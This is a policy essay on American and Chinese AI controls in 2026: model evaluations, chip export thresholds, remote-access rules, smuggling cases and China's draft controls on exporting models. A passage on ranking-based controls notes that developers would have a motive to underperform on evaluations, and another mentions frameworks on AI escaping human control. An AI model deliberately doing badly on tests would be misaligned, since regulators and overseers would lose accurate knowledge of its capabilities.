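One proposal is to assess new Chinese models within 72 hours. CAISI's published assessments have taken longer, at one week for Kimi K3, about three weeks for GLM-5.2 and five weeks for Kimi K2 Thinking. Speed matters because companies and attackers start building on a popular model within days. But the one-week test of Kimi K3 was already preliminary, with a wide margin of error, and three days would allow even less testing. Defenders could learn from a quick result that a new model is clearly stronger than the last open one, but the test could not detect subtle flaws and would be a poor basis for a ban. A sensible approach would be to treat the 72-hour result as a first warning and follow it with a full assessment.

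In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Daniel Remler (2026) proposes what should happen after a model is tested, arguing that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. The title suggests that the missing step is standardization. CAISI tests models and the Department of Homeland Security has imposed restrictions, but no public standard connects the two by stating, for example, how often a hijacking attack may succeed before a model is unfit for a bank or a federal agency. Such a standard would show developers what to fix and require officials to explain why they had restricted one model and left a worse one alone. It would apply equally well to American models, which could be awkward.

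Such restrictions can work where the government controls the buyer or regulates the user, as with federal agencies, defence contractors and banks. They cannot stop a criminal from running a copy of GLM-5.3 on their own server, so a test result can serve only as an early warning of that threat.

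## American export controls on chips and rented computing power

Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 from circulation, but the United States can try to limit the chips available for training its successors. Under the current rules, officials judge an export by the chip's performance, its destination, the company that will use it and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could base its limits on chips on what CAISI measures.

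### How officials judge a chip export

Performance comes first. The regulations measure it as total processing performance (TPP), which an exporter works out with the formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform in a second. The formula multiplies this number by 2 because each step counts as two operations. The exporter calculates TPP for every bit length the chip supports and uses the highest result. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the zeros, but the regulations exclude that figure.

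The main limits come from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put into effect on 17 November 2023. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a company could have got round the limit by combining several small, fast chips. A second category covers chips somewhat below these thresholds. The calculation does not include any evaluation of AI models.

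Officials then look at the destination. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, and an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any country in that group or to Macau. Exports to some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia also need a licence. A country's group does not depend on how capable its companies' AI models are.

The identity of the user can trigger a licence requirement even in a friendly country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that the rules follow a company's ownership, so a Frankfurt subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai counts as Chinese. The bureau also keeps the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence for American goods wherever the companies are located. A committee from the Commerce,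 State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which companies to add.

This committee judges whether a company threatens national security, so it could cite a model evaluation. But BIS put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, well over a year before CAISI tested GLM-5.2. BIS's stated reason was that the company's AI research was helping to modernise the Chinese military.

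Finally, the exporter has to consider what the chips are for. Military, nuclear, missile and chemical or biological weapons uses need a licence, as does use in certain supercomputers. A model's abilities might help officials guess how the chips will be used, but the regulations don't require that information.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security once wrote a rule that applied to AI models themselves, but never enforced it. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the rule as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It also required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies, and limited how much computing power most other countries could import.

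The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted chip imports in total processing performance (TPP). The standard allocation for a country was 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips. In its answers to exporters' questions, BIS explained that a licence for an ordinary company used up part of its host country's allocation, while a company with approved status got an allocation of its own.

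According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the same rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Without this requirement, a rival that lacked the chips to train such a model could have obtained one by copying a file. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for capability, as South Korea does, so the rule would not have covered a model below the threshold even if it had produced an alarming result in a government biology test.

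In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Biden rule. That rule had moved the older requirement about Chinese-owned companies into one of its own sections, so exporters could not be sure whether BIS was still enforcing that requirement. BIS did not clearly confirm that it was until its guidance of May 2026.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that this also removed the classification for model weights. Although the policy was meant to preserve a lead in models, an American developer that wants to run its best model in a Brazilian data centre might now need a licence for the chips but probably not for the weights, unless the recipient is itself under restrictions.

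### Selling the H20 and the H200 to China

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400, the threshold for the second category of controls for a chip of its density. It was much slower than an H100 at training, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Lutnick defended the change, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology. He also linked it to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. These reasons were commercial or diplomatic, and CAISI had not yet published a test of any Chinese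 model.

The H200 is a much bigger concession. It has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the bureau named as the other main example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have set the limit to fit products already on sale.

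The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, and the exports will not take up factory capacity needed for American orders;
- the total sent to China and Macau will be at most half of what American customers have received of the same product, measured in TPP;
- the chips are not for military or weapons use;
- the Chinese buyer checks its own customers and keeps prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely;
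- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment.

Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post by a data-centre services company, adds that the sales are subject to a 25% tariff. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

The laboratory tests the chip to make sure it is no faster than the application states. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. Nvidia therefore has to get an H200 independently tested before selling it to China, while American law does not require an independent test of a frontier model before anyone releases it.

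Another condition requires a buyer that rents out the chips to get permission from BIS before passing model weights trained on them to a user not named in the application. This lets officials see who will receive a model, but does not require anyone to find out whether it is dangerous.

BIS justified the new policy by citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. The supply conditions and the volume cap serve that aim because they give American customers priority. But BIS did not say how far Chinese models trailed American ones, or how much an extra 100,000 H200s might narrow the gap. CAISI's first assessment, published four months earlier, might have helped BIS estimate the current gap.

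Although the policy is meant to keep computing power out of Chinese hands, it is more open to deliveries to Chinese companies inside China than outside it. BIS can consider a Chinese company's application for H200s in Shanghai on its merits, but an application from the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. BIS probably had a practical reason for the difference, because the testing and certification apply only to exports from the United States.

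### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them. BIS had issued an opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was outside the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia with lawfully bought chips could therefore rent them to a developer in Beijing.

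The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, the week of the Shenzhen summit. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or owned by a parent there. The rule does not treat renting out a chip as an export.

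In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't escape the rule by not asking who rents the machines. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement can also apply later, if a data centre that served only European customers starts serving Chinese ones. A company also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because it applies however small the share of American content is.

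### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

Computing power is "significant" above a total of 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. H100s typically come in servers of eight, which makes about 95 servers, a small number for an AI data centre. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so 334 are enough.

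| Chip | Eight-bit operations a second, in trillions | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

BIS wanted the rule to hinder Chinese companies from training "advanced SI models" (SI is the administration's name for AI). The threshold is low for that purpose. A developer running 758 H100s continuously at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the point at which European law presumes systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ used in the old Diffusion Rule. A frontier developer that wanted to finish sooner would exceed the threshold many times over.

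A low threshold makes it harder to split a training run between several sites. BIS also adds together the computing power of linked data centres, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. Training one large model across those sites would be awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but the sites would be adequate for running copies of a finished model. The rule therefore seems better suited to slowing the training of new models than to limiting the use of existing ones.

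In its summary of the rule, BIS doesn't tie the 12,000,000 figure to any evaluation. To base it on CAISI's results, officials would have had to estimate how much compute DeepSeek or Moonshot needed to reach a given cyber score, which is hard to do from outside the companies.

BIS comes closest to judging AI systems in its exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop or videos on social media. BIS decided that these systems, as a class, "do not pose the same national security threat", and it does not require anyone to test individual systems. Data centre operators will have to work out how to tell a customer's recommendation models from the customer's other models, since the same chips can run both.

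Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that don't may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to most operators, because they want newer chips every year or two, but less serious for a company that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

### Licences for five countries, and checks on foundries

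The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions and a worse status in the export control system. Singapore responded by asking for "trusted access" to the chips, as AFP's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after new U.S. curbs* (2026) reported.

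Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence. They have to file monthly reports instead (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia faster than its Malaysian competitor. BIS may well trust American companies more because it can punish them more easily, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

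The rule's other main change concerns chips that a foreign company designs for itself and orders from a contract manufacturer, or foundry. A Chinese designer could place such an order through a company in a third country. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out hardware and ownership checks to help foundries and packaging companies spot these orders. These companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. One way was for a trusted packaging company to confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, since powerful AI chips usually have more. In November BIS gave designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

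### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release that announced the rule, describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

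The sentence may be an exaggeration. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing such a rule itself. Both accounts could be true if the Treasury and the Council took over a Commerce draft. Relations between the departments were bad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late against the company Megaspeed, and that Trump had acknowledged the tension.

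The Treasury has written the year's most important chip rule, and it had already helped design the classified tests of frontier models. If test results ever influence chip policy, they might therefore go through the Treasury instead of Commerce, which would make them harder for outsiders to see.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to customers including Chinese companies. Under BIS's own interpretation, these rentals were lawful before November. American officials separately suspect that Megaspeed physically diverted restricted Nvidia chips. The company denies wrongdoing.

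A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

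BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not state that any diversion had happened (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to sell these companies anything covered by the American export regulations, and BIS will normally refuse one.

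Press reports and officials disagree about the 17 months between the inspection and the listing. According to 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, American newspapers had reported that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials in August 2025, while the Commerce and Justice departments presented the handover to Justice as normal procedure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce had paused its inquiry because Justice asked it to, which fits the official version better. But a criminal investigation does not explain why the listing took so long, since the government listed the company while that investigation was still under way. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

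The facts in Singapore are also unsettled. Its government confirmed that it had looked into possible false declarations about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that the police had found no offence but had warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and that investigations were continuing.

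Beyond Megaspeed, the two departments counted 17 people charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, for allegedly smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newsletter from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a far higher figure. It estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That is roughly a million H100s, if each accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. At around $30,000 each, they would cost some $30 billion. The criminal cases cover only what prosecutors think they can prove, so the true figure is probably higher than theirs, but outsiders cannot confirm SemiAnalysis's estimate.

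### How much BIS can enforce

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year to license and police exports of every kind, from chips to aircraft parts. The H200 rule requires its staff to check supply figures, security plans and lists of remote users. The November rule adds to their work five countries and an unknown number of data centres, often with complicated ownership. Much of the checking therefore falls to chipmakers and data centres, which have to investigate their own customers and lose business if they find something wrong.

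Money and staff are only part of the problem, since BIS can add a company to the Entity List without inspecting every chip. In *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, Faisal (2026) cites Reuters in describing the Megaspeed listing as the first since October 2025. If so, the trade truce with China probably explains the gap more than a shortage of investigators does.

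During those 13 months, CAISI reported on five Chinese models, from Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.3, but none of these evaluations led to a new listing. BIS eventually acted over the suspected movement of chips.

### Industry's objections and the replies

Chipmakers' oldest complaint is that the controls give their Chinese competitors a protected market. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration. The complaint is stronger for chips that Chinese companies can nearly match, such as the H20, than for the newest ones. When American customers are waiting for chips, a possibility the H200 rule's conditions provide for, Nvidia can sell elsewhere much of what it would have sold in China.

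The November rule threatens a different business, sales to data centres outside China. Wright (2026), in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, described an administration trying to cut off Chinese users without wrecking American companies' overseas trade. A Thai operator that has to wait for a licence might turn to Chinese chips, which the full-stack export packages are supposed to prevent. Scissors and Wong (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, are dismissive of this sort of argument. They wrote that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". Their criticism is reasonable where the customer's main business is renting chips to Chinese developers. It is weaker for a Thai hospital or bank, and a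 quick, predictable licensing process would answer most of the objection to the rule for such customers.

Companies also dislike that BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explained that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. The usual reply is that a long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to rent more capacity. That justifies closing the remote-access gap quickly, but it hardly justifies rushing changes to the rules for foundries, which already had to make checks. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advised companies to focus on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres.

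The most serious legal objection is that BIS could now treat some past arrangements as having been unlawful and penalise operators that relied on its opinions of 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster found that BIS had made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese customers. Regulators can change their guidance, but companies will trust future guidance less if they can be punished for following the old version.

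Congress could settle the question of authority through the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill passed the House by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. Other bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for advanced chips to China, have Commerce track chips after sale, or press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. None of these proposals, as ABC News described them, would require officials to consider an evaluation of a model.

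Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as a choice between making deals with China over technology and enforcing the controls robustly, and predicts something in between. The 2026 rules already seem to fall between the two. The January rule lets BIS license up to 200,000 H200s for China if American customers have received 400,000. Under the November rule, a data centre abroad needs a licence before it provides Chinese companies with the computing power of 758 H200s.

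## China's strategy and its controls on exporting AI models

Since November 2026, American export law has covered chips and rented computing power but no longer singled out model weights. By contrast, two Chinese ministries proposed in October 2026 to require licences for exporting the country's most capable models, although Chinese companies had been releasing such models for free for the previous two years.

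### AI Plus and the offer to other countries

The central document of China's AI strategy is an opinion, usually called "AI Plus", that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It focuses mostly on AI adoption. The State Council wants smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it lists science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government among the areas to transform. Safety and open-source development are two of several supporting measures. The State Council warns about models that are opaque, invent facts or discriminate, and it encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' records.

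China set out the international half of its strategy at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan calls for shared systems of risk testing, exchange of information about threats, help for developing countries and a leading role for the United Nations. It also favours the open flow of non-sensitive technical resources. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai.

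In October 2026 the commerce ministry promised easier terms for technology exports between the organisation's members if the exports serve training, technology sharing or joint rule-making, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a Xinhua report by 谢 and 黄 (2026). This suggests that membership may bring quicker export licences from Beijing, whereas Washington offers friendly countries packages of chips and models.

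### Who tests models in China, and what they can stop

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can legally block some generative AI services from launching, a power that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. By March 2025, 346 services had done so.

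A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the criteria for the assessment. The developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese politics and history. This second limit prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse all sensitive questions. The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy, but it has no equivalent of UK AISI's simulated network attacks.

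A bad test result in China can stop a product, but mostly because of what the product might say. The measures also exclude services not offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer that sells only to foreigners, or posts weights on a foreign website, faces much less of this testing.

China addresses dangerous capabilities and loss of control in non-binding documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency centre revised in September 2025, discusses AI systems escaping human control or helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of open-source release. It grades risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. China's nearest counterpart to the foreign testing institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state-backed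 laboratories formed in early 2025. Its members publish evaluations and represent China at international meetings, but they cannot block a model's release.

The framework only advises companies, but binding rules may follow. In 2026, the national standards body ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, which would bind companies in China (国家标准委, 2026). The first on the list covers basic safety requirements for applications of AI agents. Its effect will depend largely on whether the drafters require tests of what an agent can do, or only paperwork about how a company manages it.

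### Why Chinese companies gave their models away

Chinese companies began releasing open-weight models by their own choice. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed protects its owner only briefly in such a fast-moving field, and that openness helps attract talent. Officials embraced open release more enthusiastically after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous.

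China's official position is that openness spreads the benefits of AI to countries that cannot build it. 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account tied to the state broadcaster, contrasts this with two American approaches. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries by how sensitive they were, while a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive would sort them by camp, with a coalition of democracies controlling the supply chain. The commentary also argues that open release lets many more people check a leading model for dangers than a closed laboratory would, because testing one takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train it.

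That argument is stronger than it may seem to a Western reader. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, for example, depended on published weights. But if an outside tester finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, the developer can no longer recall that version.

Americans tend to see China's approach as a commercial and political strategy. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) called it "fast following" and reported that people in Washington were asking whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home and how to get other countries to adopt American ones. He was writing after new releases by Moonshot and Alibaba seemed to have cut the American lead from months to weeks, although the government tests that summer measured a lead of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Chow disclosed that Alibaba owns his newspaper. On this view, free models attract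 users who would otherwise pay American companies, and developers who build products around a Chinese model become reluctant to switch.

The shortage of chips is probably another reason Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A company that serves its model over the internet pays for the computing power used for every answer, while a company that publishes weights leaves users to supply their own. Publishing weights is therefore a cheap way for a developer with few chips to reach foreign customers. Rhodium Group estimates that even if Washington makes deals with Beijing instead of enforcing its controls strictly, the United States will have up to seven times as much installed compute in 2027 as Chinese firms can use from all sources.

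The two accounts are compatible. A Kenyan start-up that downloads a free model benefits whatever the motives of the Chinese government or the developer, and China gains a user. But the accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when Chinese models reach the frontier. If openness is a principle, it will continue, whereas leading developers will start to restrict access if it is only a tactic for catching up. On 1 October 2026, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Beijing published its draft controls two weeks later.

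### The unwinding of the Manus sale

The case of Manus, a Chinese start-up, had shown Chinese officials how a valuable AI company could leave before anyone stopped it. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, gives the chronology. Manus attracted great attention in spring 2025 with an AI agent that could carry out tasks for its user. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion and build its agent technology into Meta's own products.

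Chinese agencies opened an investigation less than two weeks after Meta's deal to buy Manus became public. In April 2026 the state planning commission's office for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. In August Manus said it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was operating independently again.

By then Manus had formally been a Singaporean company for a year. The Chinese government maintained that technology from China remains subject to Chinese review even after its owners move abroad. Researchers at Fudan University described Manus's approach with a term that translates roughly as "going abroad by taking a bath." It means that a company sheds its Chinese origin in a third country and then sells itself to an American buyer.

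Officials got their way, but late and awkwardly, because Meta and Manus had to separate after agreeing to merge. The government has since written rules to catch such moves earlier. State Council regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026, and 荣 describes them as governing a company's people and shares, while the October draft defines which technologies count as national assets. If that draft had applied in 2025, Manus would probably have needed approval to transfer its intellectual property to Singapore, months before Meta made an offer.

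### Announcement No. 48

The draft would add to a catalogue, kept by China since 2001, of technologies that exporters may not sell abroad or may sell only with a licence. The catalogue covers know-how (patents, designs and processes) rather than finished goods. To export a restricted technology, a company must first apply for a letter of intent, and officials have 30 working days to decide. The company may begin serious negotiations with the foreign buyer only after it receives the letter. Once the contract is signed, the company submits it to the commerce ministry, which has another 15 working days to check it and issue the licence. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of an earlier version of the catalogue, notes that the July 2025 revision added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, and describes this as a sign that China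 is confident it leads the world in them.

On 16 October 2026 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, published Announcement No. 48 jointly with the science ministry. The two proposed to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They would ban the export of 14 and restrict 26. The AI entries fall into four groups:

- Large models. The draft would ban exports of models that companies train on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese data law, and restrict those trained on the next class down, "important data". It would also restrict the core technology of the most advanced models.
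- Agents. High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government functions could not leave the country. Other capable agents would need a licence.
- Cyber tools. The ministries would ban exports of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities.
- Chips and clusters. Licences would cover the design of AI processors, including the stacked designs that Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists, and the fast links that join chips in large clusters.

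Whether China's export controls apply to a model depends as much on how it reaches foreign users as on what it can do. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the question is whether restricted technology leaves China.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software query the model) | Not a technology export |
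| A light version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Export, full licence |
| By publishing the weights | Export, automatic licence |
| By downloading weights already public | Outside the controls |
| By buying the technology or the company | Export, full licence |

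A Chinese company would therefore need permission to install an unpublished model in a foreign bank's data centre, although the bank could use the same model over the internet without permission.

Developers can publish model weights under an automatic licence, which officials say they will grant almost as soon as a developer files. This is generous, but developers still have to file. The ministry therefore gets advance notice of every major release, and it could one day take longer to approve them.

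### The registration duty

Announcement No. 48 includes a registration rule that took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is published, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register on a commerce ministry website. Registration is required when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can require it in other cases. The rule also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

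The company reports its own identity, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. As the announcement is worded, the company is notifying officials, not asking permission, even for technologies that the ministries intend to ban. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said the ministry wanted to learn the demand for such exports and prevent risks. Put less diplomatically, advance notice of a ban tempts companies to sell before it takes effect, and the register shows officials which companies are trying to do so.

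The closure Fedasiuk described has not happened so far. A week after the announcement, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The outlet has an incentive to report smooth compliance, but Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in November, when the registration duty was in force, supports its account.

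### Three ways for a model to become restricted

For the core technology of large models, the draft has three alternative tests. 荣 reports them from the list attached to the announcement. A model is restricted if:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- its capability is at a globally leading level, which means a place in the top ten.

The second test catches models that the first would miss. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

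C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Many Chinese models use only a small part of themselves at a time. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A model of this type could have 2 trillion parameters and still be far below 10²⁶.

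According to 荣, three Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The controls cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, but not the open versions of the other two, because those are already public. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is too small for the size test, but it ranks in the world's top ten and would qualify under the third test if DeepSeek had not published it in full.

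Under the third test, an evaluation result triggers an export control. None of the American chip rules works like this. If the draft becomes law as 荣 describes it, a Chinese company's freedom to license a model abroad will depend partly on how well the model scores in evaluations.

A ranking is an odd way to decide which models to control, because a model can leave the top ten, and escape the controls, when ten others improve, even though it is as dangerous as before. A mediocre chatbot with exceptional hacking skills might never enter the top ten. A developer hoping for a foreign licensing deal would have a motive to do badly on the tests or stay off the leaderboard altogether. 荣 also doesn't name the ranking, and unless the ministries specify one, lawyers will be able to dispute which models the controls cover. Rankings based on users' votes often disagree with those that combine benchmark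 scores, and several of the best-known rankings are American.

Timing is also a problem, because outsiders can usually rank a model only after its release. By then, an open-weight model is in the public domain and outside the rules, and foreigners are using a closed one through an API, which the draft doesn't cover. The rules would then apply only to the sale or licensing of closed models and the sale of the companies that own them.

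The entries on agents rely even more on test scores. An agent's planning technology becomes restricted if it can break a job into at least 20 consecutive steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing the work and 90% success on each part. The threshold for groups of agents is 60 working at once, finishing in no more than twice the time of a single agent and agreeing at least 85% of the time. The threshold for tool use is 200 outside tools, with 90% accuracy in picking the right one and 90% success on jobs that need three or more. These success rates mean little without a fixed set of tasks. An agent might succeed 95% of the time at booking trains but only 40% of the time at repairing software, even if both jobs take 20 steps.

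### The weakness of compute thresholds

President Biden set the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in his October 2023 order to determine which developers had to report to the government. Officials in Washington and Seoul later adopted the figure, but it has become less suitable over time.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that his company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A regulator who relied on this threshold alone would therefore have missed most of the year's models from one of the world's two or three leading developers. In China, where developers have fewer chips, the compute test may catch hardly any models, and regulators would have to rely almost entirely on the other two tests.

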